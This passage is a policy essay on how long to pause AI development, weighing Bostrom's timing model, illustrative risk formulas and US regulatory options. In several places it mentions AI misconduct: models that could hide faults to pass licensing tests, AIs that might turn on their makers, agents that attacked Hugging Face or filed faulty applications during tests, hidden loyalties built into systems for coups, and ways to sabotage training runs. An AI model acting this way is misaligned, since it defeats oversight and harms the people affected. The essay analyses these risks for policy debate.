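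A slower pace also lets the technology spread before anyone gets far ahead. Under Plan A, the United States and China would raise the permitted level of capability together, and people all over the world could use the resulting systems. A co-author of the scenario gave another reason for wide access in a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement. AIs may not become good at philosophy by default, which matters if people are going to ask them what a good future looks like. If many people can work with roughly human-level AIs for years, some of those people may make progress on this problem.

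Institutions also need time to grow. Another reader of the announcement imagined an American AI safety agency with 200 staff, trying to judge whether a new training technique from India was dangerous while also handling complaints about biased models and harm to fish. The reader thought it would be hard for such an agency to more than double in size each year. At that rate it would take over three years to reach 2,000 people, so a pause of a few months would help regulators little, even if it helped researchers a lot.

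### Months, by spending the lead

A pause under Plan C can last only as long as the front-runner's lead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this a relatively attractive kind of pause. It needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up.

Bostrom also argues that a pause of even a few months could matter a great deal if it comes at the right moment. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once a developer has AGI, researchers can test it directly and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom expects this to produce a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

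In one version of Bostrom's model, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent a year for the five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. A risk that began at 50 per cent would fall to about 33 per cent after six months and 26 per cent after 1.3 years. Another five years would reduce it only to about 20 per cent. With these rates, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 1.3 years as the best pause for a starting risk of 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80 per cent. Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them.

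If AIs could do alignment research, more of it would get done in the same number of months. An AI that thought a hundred times faster than a person could fit fifty years of thinking into six months, though it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Someone who expects AIs like this to be honest and good at the work can reasonably hope that Plan C would be enough.

The main objection to Plan C is that less careful rivals will catch up. A developer that spends six months of a nine-month lead has three months left for whatever goes wrong next. If it spends all nine, a company that has done much less safety work may take the next step. The developer may also misjudge its lead. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead at present and puts any lead at a few months. A rival shown clear evidence of danger might agree to stop too, which would extend the pause. But the leader can't count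 on this, so Plan C works best if alignment turns out to be fairly easy once researchers have the right system to work on.

### Ten years at expert level

A slowdown that includes the main rivals can last longer. In Plan A, AI development speeds up again in the early 2030s under joint supervision, and in the mid-2030s both countries stop at AIs around the level of top human geniuses. Alexander says the plan is then to spend about ten years using these AIs to solve alignment, along with most other problems. But in the story, people give the AIs some control over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, which leaves less time than that.

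This stopping point answers Tabarrok's objection to a pause in 2023, because researchers would have very capable models to study and work with. The hope is that guarded data centres could still contain these models. One of the scenario's authors said that if this kind of control fails below expert level, the stop should come earlier, at a level where control still works.

Bostrom takes a similar view of the order of events, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it at scale. His pauses are mostly shorter than Plan A's. He also warns that pausing too early may convince people that pausing is pointless and make them refuse to pause again when it would help.

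### A simple model of delay

An illustrative formula shows what has to be true for each length to make sense:

Total risk = 0.5·exp(−T/s) + h·T

Here T is the number of years of delay. Launching superintelligence without any delay carries a 50 per cent risk of disaster. The number s is how many years of work it takes to reduce the risk from misalignment to about 37 per cent of its starting level. The yearly risk of waiting is h, which covers a broken deal, a covert project (AI development hidden from the other parties) and other disasters. Another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it removes more misalignment risk than h adds, so the best delay is s·ln(1/(2hs)) years. All the numbers in the table are invented.

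| s, in years | h, per year | Best delay | Risk at best delay | Risk after 6 months | Risk after 10 years | Risk after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | about 3 years | 8% | 31% | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 2% | about 8 years | 26% | 46% | 27% | 60% |
| 20 | 2% | about 4.5 years | 49% | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.5% | about 32 years | 26% | 49% | 35% | 26% |

If alignment can be solved quickly, as in the top row, even a six-month pause removes a large part of the danger, which is the case for Plan C. When s is 5 years, a few months barely help, and the best length is about a decade. When s is 20 years and waiting is still dangerous, no pause helps much, and even the best one, at only four and a half years, leaves the risk near 49 per cent. A pause of several decades makes sense in the bottom row, where alignment is just as hard but waiting is four times safer.

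So someone who supports a halt because alignment is very hard also has to believe that the world can wait safely for a long time. In this formula the lowest achievable risk depends only on h multiplied by s, which is why the second and fourth rows both end at 26 per cent. Making the wait half as dangerous therefore lowers that risk by as much as making alignment twice as quick. If s were 25 years and h were 2 per cent, any delay would increase the risk.

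The formula is crude, mostly in ways that make long delays look worse than they are. It adds up the yearly risks, so 2 per cent a year for 30 years becomes 60 per cent, although the true cumulative chance is about 45 per cent. It also keeps s and h fixed, although much of the disagreement between supporters of a decade-long pause and supporters of a halt is about whether people could change them.

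### How dangerous it is to wait

Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades until tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023. New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, by his count. An agreement with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of surviving about 14 years, and one with a 2 per cent chance has an even chance of surviving about 34. Alexander concludes that the countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

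Alexander also worries about hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and he assumes that a cheating government would use the remaining 1.5 per cent to build the most dangerous AI it could. The project calculates that such a government would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Technology outside the hidden projects also keeps improving. Training that today needs a city-sized data centre may eventually need only a university department's equipment, and inspectors could not find every setup that small. Alexander says stopping this completely might require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. His last reason is that AI could protect people from other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. As alignment work makes AI safer and the other dangers grow, further delay eventually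 does more harm than good. He expects this to happen after decades rather than centuries.

Supporters of a long halt can reply that a broken deal need not lead to catastrophe. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and the race that follows has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the yearly risk is 2 per cent. If the race had only a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the yearly risk would be 0.5 per cent, and a halt of about 32 years would look reasonable even if alignment were as hard as in the bottom row of the table.

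One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a way to make the collapse of a deal less dangerous. Under the deal, governments would destroy many of the AI chips, the factories that make them, and the specialised machines that print the finest circuits. They would also disperse the teams who know how to build all this. If the deal failed, the reader expected everyone to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI again, which would leave time to negotiate another agreement. The reader also trusted governments far more to control physical objects than to regulate new research ideas, and doubted that officials could slow progress on those ideas by more than a factor of two.

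One *AI 2040* author replied that this plan might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make covert projects more valuable. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips might allow one country to pull far ahead if everyone else had given up advanced computing, whereas it gives little advantage when everyone else has enormous data centres. The reader was less worried, partly because spies would probably discover the project and partly because chips seem to wear out after about five years. A secret AI would also have fewer computers and robots to take over in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The author did not think it was obvious who was right.

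A pause can also make the eventual restart more dangerous. Computing power built up during the pause, usually called compute overhang, would make progress faster once the pause ended. Bostrom adds that better algorithms can build up in the same way, and that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After ten years, the same budget would go roughly 32,000 times further.

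Plan A allows more computing power but tries to slow algorithmic progress, partly because governments could destroy the chips if the agreement failed. One reader objected that a lucky discovery would have a larger effect with so much hardware available. Another preferred heavy limits on the chip supply, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving. These limits would also slow algorithmic progress if, as another commenter claimed, about 90 per cent of it depends on scale. In a discussion of thezvi's article on Plan A, a commenter pointed out that sudden advances that work with far less computing power than frontier systems use have been rare. However, a longer halt gives more time for one to occur.

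This possibility led one reader to call for restrictions on publishing and sharing AI research, like government restrictions on military radar and nuclear weapons. One of the scenario's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and developers' safety arguments. Another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both knew of a very efficient method, each government could use it in secret. The reader admitted that this would still be very bad, but hoped mainly to delay the discovery.

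The danger of waiting also depends on whether the world would get better or worse in the meantime. The reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry found the long-term trends encouraging. If the great powers of 2126 got on as well as France and Germany do now, restarting AI development then would be much safer than continuing it today. Alexander's list of growing dangers suggests that the world would get worse. A century of European history could support either view, since France and Germany became friends only after the Second World War.

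### Whether AIs can help to solve alignment

Nate Soares of MIRI prefers a halt because he expects people who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. This would undermine the decade of work at the centre of Plan A. Researchers who consult the same few systems could all be misled in the same way. If those systems share a subtle error, or tend to agree with whatever their users hope is true, the researchers may become more confident every year without getting any closer to a solution. In the formula above, part of the misalignment risk would then never fall. If 20 of the original 50 percentage points came from mistakes that AI-assisted research could not correct, the risk would stay at 20 per cent or more however long that research continued.

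Alexander is aware of the problem and jokes about an assistant that cheerfully admits its alignment scheme would have destroyed humanity. He proposes using the first AIs cautiously to try to make them trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. They could then put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. Ideally, they would replace today's systems with more mathematical ones that people can prove things about. A proof would partly answer Soares, because people can check it without trusting its author. They would still have to decide for themselves what the proof should establish, and they could get that wrong with an AI's help.

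People who favour a halt also disagree about how far alignment research depends on frontier models. One reader contrasted the large laboratories with MIRI and independent researchers such as John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes, whose theoretical work needs hardly any computing power and may not need much for decades. If that is the right kind of work, stopping the laboratories would do little harm to alignment research and would give theorists more time. MIRI's turn from technical research to policy gives some reason for doubt. Theory may still be the only route to a solution, but nobody has shown that it would succeed within thirty years.

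A halt could also be hard to end. Barnett and Scher would end it only once there was justified confidence, but someone could always ask for more. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whoever was in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors would then have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but not if a single international body controlled the decision. Alexander sees less harm in a long wait once trusted AIs can prevent coups and nuclear war. If those AIs said superintelligence would not be safe until 2100, he would wait until then.

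### Waiting for people to become smarter

Some supporters of a halt want to use the time to make people more intelligent. Bostrom says that Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky propose a ban with no time limit but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with genetically engineered geniuses helping humanity through the transition. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought Plan S lacked a way to make people more intelligent. The reader suspected that we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, another thirty years of research by people like us might not achieve much, but smarter people could find solutions, or ways to delay superintelligence longer, that nobody has thought of yet.

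The reader imagined raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points. The average person would then reach a score that about one person in 700 reaches today. The scenario's author had been thinking of a small group of exceptional children and considered it almost impossible to raise everyone's intelligence that much within 30 years, because most people would have to accept the technology and would probably want to see the first generation grow up before using it.

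Commenters who know the biology were more hopeful about enhancing some people. One thought that choosing or editing genes before birth would very probably raise a person's intelligence by two standard deviations, and fairly probably by three to six. Another, who is starting an organisation to study enhancement in adults, called an earlier proposal for adult gene editing very overoptimistic and said it would need major breakthroughs, but still thought that editing before birth would quite likely work within a couple of decades. Children born then would need at least another twenty years to become researchers, so a halt meant to produce this workforce would have to last about 40 years. That wait would add about 18 percentage points of risk if the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent, and more than 50 if it is 2 per cent.

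The scenario's author also doubted that smarter people would necessarily be more careful. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic already have very high IQs, and a smarter generation might just build superintelligence faster. The reader replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the few who tried. The reader also argued that a more intelligent world would probably cope with AI better than ours, if a much less intelligent one would cope worse. Both could be right, because intelligence may help people see the danger and also help a reckless minority act before the rest can respond.

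### The lives and growth forgone

Even a pause that goes well delays the faster growth that advanced AI could bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk might be worth accepting for that growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. People should stop using it when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. A typical American value for a year of life is about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the limit is 10, so people should use AI until they are rich enough for the value to rise from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, the limit is 5, which is below the current 6, so they should not start.

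How long they should run the AI at a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction depends on how much people value further wealth. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If returns diminish faster, so that wellbeing has a ceiling however rich people get, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 per cent richer and accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

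The answer changes if AI also helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income, and they are directly comparable to the years that extinction would take. Jones finds that large cuts in mortality can justify large risks, even for people who care a lot about the future. The strongest argument against delay is therefore that people would die while waiting for AI to extend their lives.

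About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He assumes that without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everybody was below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo has compared even Plan A to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Bostrom thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for a patient who will die without it.

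Bostrom then asks how long to delay superintelligence while safety work reduces the risk. If p is the starting risk and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, the best delay is (1/r)·ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1 in 1,400. Ordinary deaths count against each year of waiting, much like h in the simpler formula. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years.

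Bostrom says his main result, that long waits are rarely best, holds under changes to the model. This is true when safety work makes reasonable progress, but the answers become unstable when progress is slow. The table's figures come from several versions of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, each adding one assumption to the version above it.

| Version of the model | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
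|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after superintelligence is twice as good | 6.7 years | launch at once | 27.1 years |
| Each extra year of life is worth less than the last | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

The results in the first column are close to Plan A's decade in every version. In the middle column, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years depending on fairly ordinary assumptions about how people value the future. Many supporters of a halt would put themselves in the last column, where most versions favour waiting several decades. So someone who is very pessimistic about alignment could accept Bostrom's method and still support a halt.

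Other models have been fragile too. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden extended Jones's work to cover pauses, but later found an error in the code that calculated the best length for a pause. The corrected code showed that pausing was worthwhile in some cases. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder weighed the danger that builds up each year against the one-off danger of launching superintelligence, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should.

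Bostrom's analysis counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and if they matter too, ordinary deaths during a delay weigh much less against extinction. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on that view, very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He set future generations aside in the 2026 paper and said that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still read it as an argument for rushing ahead, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances.

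Delay would also harm some people more than others. People who are old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year wait, while a healthy 20-year-old probably would. Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay.

How much people lose by waiting depends heavily on how advanced AI is when development stops. Under Plan A, they would have expert-level AIs during the pause, and Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035 and economies that more than double in a year. Even a small part of this would greatly reduce the loss from waiting. In the version of Bostrom's model with the safety windfall and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if medicine cuts death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence, and to almost 15 years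 if people also discount the future less. A halt at today's level would forgo most of these benefits, though one reader of the Plan A announcement would still allow narrow AI systems for developing drugs.

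## When one government acts alone

Unlike a company that pauses on its own, a government can slow every competitor in its territory at once. Because most of the leading AI companies are American, the United States could do more alone than any other country. Its options range from asking companies for information to running the leading project itself or attacking projects abroad. The stronger options give officials more power to stop something dangerous, but officials could also abuse that power.

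### Disclosure, audits and incident reports

The lightest rules require companies to admit auditors, report serious incidents and publish how they handle dangerous models. Some American states already have such rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, October 2026) reports that developers must register from November. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that state laws, including those in Illinois, will remain the baseline for companies while Congress debates.

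The federal government has mostly relied on companies' promises. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

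Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Clayton is considering a legal duty to report incidents. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

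Rules like these help with faults that somebody can see, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In July, it was Hugging Face that detected the attack by OpenAI's agents. Auditors with good access might catch more, and so might employees who can speak up safely, which is why Kokotajlo wants legal protection for whistleblowers. Disclosure may show the public how fast companies are automating their research, but it does little to stop them from racing.

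### Licences and limits on computing power

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. National Law Review mentions a proposal for a federal charter for AI companies, modelled on the one for banks.

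Licensing can hold back a model that fails the required tests, but a model that hides its faults may still pass. And if developers need a licence only for public release, they can keep using an unlicensed model for their own research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

A limit on computing power directly restricts research. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use, for example, 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and development. This would also push them towards automating other people's jobs before their own. He thinks that order would be much better for the world. In an invented example, a company that now uses half its compute for research would have to cut its research compute by 60 per cent. But if its total compute doubled every year, its research compute would return to the old level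 in about 16 months. The government would therefore need to lower the permitted research share over time or also cap total compute. Auditors would also have to stop companies from counting their own researchers as customers.

These limits would do more than disclosure to reduce racing among American companies, because all of them would face the same restriction. They wouldn't bind anyone abroad.

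### Emergency orders

The American government has already taken a leading model off the market. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department required an export licence for any foreign person to use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department feared jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and that both models went offline for users worldwide.

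The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again, but News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only to a vetted group. Anthropic had already chosen to restrict access in April, when it gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, only to selected companies so they could strengthen their defences first.

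An order like this would be valuable if a released model suddenly proved dangerous, but it is less useful against misalignment inside a company. The June order restricted who could use two finished models and, as reported, did not stop Anthropic from training others. It also applied to only one company, although the government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 at about the same time. OpenAI complied, but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

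### Taking over the leading project

A government could nationalise part of AI development, directing chips to its own project while companies keep serving customers, or it could bring all frontier development into a single project. A single American project would have no domestic rival to fall behind if its managers stopped to investigate a fault. It could also apply the same safeguards everywhere and protect its models better from theft. Researchers would still have to work out how to align a superintelligence.

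Barnett and Scher rate a national project as low-risk for misuse but high-risk for loss of control, war and a lasting authoritarian regime. They rate the present light-touch approach only medium on the last two. They list seven things the project would have to do:

- stay ahead of other countries
- keep its capabilities from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome any technical limits
- avoid building misaligned systems
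- turn its advantage in AI into a decisive one
- prevent a power grab

If each of the seven independently had an 80 per cent chance, an invented figure, the chance of managing them all would be about 21 per cent. Parikh adds that such a strategy makes most sense for people who are very confident that the dominant country would behave much better than the others, or who most fear what would happen if many people had powerful AI.

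Forethought, a research organisation, gives arguments for and against centralising in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Combining the West's computing power could enlarge America's lead, which would give it less reason to race and more time to pause later. But a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, or try harder to steal the models. Forethought considers the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively guesses that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power.

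A national project could easily start a military race, even if its managers wanted only to be careful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the project as a guarded compound in the desert that rivals could watch by satellite. China would have to assume that the Americans might lose control of their AI or use it to dominate everyone else. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, which would give China a strong reason to attack or to speed up its own work. Fear would then lead each side to accept more risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk above 10 per cent, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

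### Sabotaging foreign projects

Plan B, the sabotage of rival projects, would let the United States gain time without anyone's consent. The extra time would not reduce the risk of misalignment if American developers used it to race, so Plan B also requires some restraint from them.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe what sabotage would involve. A state would start by spying, then perhaps bribe or threaten insiders to corrupt training data, or have hackers quietly spoil a training run. Training runs are unpredictable enough that engineers might mistake the damage for bad luck. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that use missiles. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it.

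China can do all this too, which is a problem for Plan B. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each side holds back because the other would wreck its attempt. They think MAIM already exists, but that governments would have to maintain it. Each side should make clear which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres away from cities, keep chips from terrorists and allow some inspection, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves customers.

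MAIM would restrain racing more evenly than Plan B because it slows both the country making the threats and the country receiving them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it promising for this reason, but doubts that it could stop AI progress permanently and warns of military escalation. If the leading projects became very hard to hack, a country could threaten them only with missiles, which would make every dispute much more dangerous. Barnett and Scher note that security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

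There is also no agreed point at which ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence concerns an attack that everyone would notice. With AI, a government might have to use a stolen progress report to decide whether to attack, knowing that a false alarm could start a war and that waiting a few months could be too long.

### Punishing a company that disagrees

A government that can restrict a company can also use that power to punish it. In one American example, the Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations broke down. In late February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label usually meant for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He made the designation formal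 on 3 March. It bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled one of them unlawful. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

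The department has a serious argument, because an army needs to know that its tools will work, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide which lawful operations go ahead. The appeals court noted that Claude contains restrictions chosen by Anthropic. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment. The judges still relied partly on the company's theoretical ability to send updates. The department could also have protected itself by changing suppliers, without telling its contractors what to use.

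Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons afterwards, and that current and future administrations could now punish any company they disliked. They also warned that companies would hesitate to build in safeguards if they could lose government business over one the government didn't want.

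The case is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

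The June order against Fable 5 may have been unrelated to this quarrel. Officials cited a jailbreak as the reason and withdrew the order within three weeks. But if the same administration can both blacklist a company and suspend its products, the company's rivals may decide it is safer to agree with the government than to argue with it.

### Capture by the companies

Regulators can also become too friendly with the companies they regulate. Officials rely on those companies for much of the information and expertise they need, and a company may care far more about one technical rule than any voter does. The resulting rules can be easy for large companies to meet but still keep small competitors out. For example, OpenAI could easily afford a hypothetical $50 million licence, but the fee might bankrupt a start-up.

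Some of the signs are visible in Washington. The accord largely leaves the companies to police themselves, and the Super Intelligence Force lists David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, as an outside participant. Clayton said in an interview that he wants frank discussions with the companies and doesn't want to hold them back. But this could also be ordinary consultation, and he said in the same interview that companies are responsible when their products hack someone.

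The government's expertise may be weak. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether recent staffing and leadership changes have reduced the capacity of the former US AI Safety Institute. The firm also reports that Democrats are investigating the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China and may ask whether the industry applied pressure, though they have not yet shown that it did.

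### Leaders who no longer need people

Barak's point that human officials can refuse orders applies to coups too. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle to a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that everyone else believes are neutral, such as military robots that pass their security tests. Or a few officials could keep the best AI for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks to themselves and use it to gain power until they were ready to attempt a coup.

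Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Nationalisation would give heads of state and military officials much more of what they would need for it. Leaving AI with the companies wouldn't remove the danger, because their chief executives lead AI projects.

Davidson and colleagues want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want developers to audit their models for hidden loyalties. Some of the Pentagon's actions in 2026 conflicted with these recommendations. It removed one of the few leading suppliers from its systems after that supplier had refused to help with mass surveillance, an obvious tool for anyone trying to stay in power. This weakens two of the protections that would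 make a coup harder, though it falls far short of preparing for one.

### Secrecy

Governments tend to classify whatever they consider important to national security. This may keep dangerous methods from terrorists and rivals, but it also makes it harder for outside experts to spot mistakes. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish how they train their models and what is happening in their research clusters, because this would improve safety research and because people deserve to know what values the AIs have. A secret national project would withhold this information and hide any loyalties built into the AIs from the people best placed to find them.

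The Fable 5 affair was a mild case. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, complained that the Commerce Department never explained its controls. The government mentioned jailbreaks, but neither it nor Anthropic said what had changed to make the models acceptable. So other developers couldn't tell what standard they had to meet, and researchers couldn't judge whether the fix worked or was needed.

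### Rules aimed at the wrong thing

Politicians usually respond to what voters can see. WilmerHale found that candidates in November campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These are real problems, but solving them would do little about an AI that hides its aims.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that voters approved more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, and quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned American capacity growth. If the bans lasted, they might slow AI more than any safety law has. But they could also send construction abroad, and developers could still use existing data centres for the most dangerous research. Because the slowdown would be accidental, it might also end for reasons unrelated to safety, such as cheaper electricity. For now, analysts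 expect AI spending to remain strong in 2027, according to *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026).

Security officials tend to look for a foreign enemy. The June order was about foreign users, but the attack on Hugging Face a month later came from an American company's own tests. The Justice Department's AI task force, created in November, will concentrate on foreign states, organised crime and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Clayton's group takes a wider view. It asked the president's science advisers to study the control of models as well as cybersecurity and biological risks, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

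### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, which gives them more power to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They will be able to demand documents and testimony about decisions like the one on Fable 5. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

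New laws will be harder to pass. WilmerHale counts 256 Democrats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 and 67 if every member votes. Trump has said he is "100% in favor" of the technology. Democrats also disagree about licences, liability and taxes. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to begin the new Congress with a pause and a ban on superintelligence. According to National Law Review, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election, though bipartisan bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act have a better chance.

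In the United States, licensing and compute limits, with public rules that apply to every company, would probably need a new law. But a president can blacklist a supplier or suspend a model under existing powers, and can sabotage a foreign project in secret. Until at least January 2029, it may therefore be easier to use the powers most open to abuse than to pass the laws that could replace them.

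### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Besides the compute limits and whistleblower protections, he wants the government to track chips, hire people who understand AI, and either enforce its export controls or repeal them. He argues that regulating American companies would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress.

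Acting first has other advantages. If an American AI is more likely than not to turn on its makers, as Kokotajlo believes, then Americans would be safer if their country slowed down, whatever China does. The United States would also have working rules to offer in its new AI dialogue with China, and could better answer the suspicion that it wants only China to stop.

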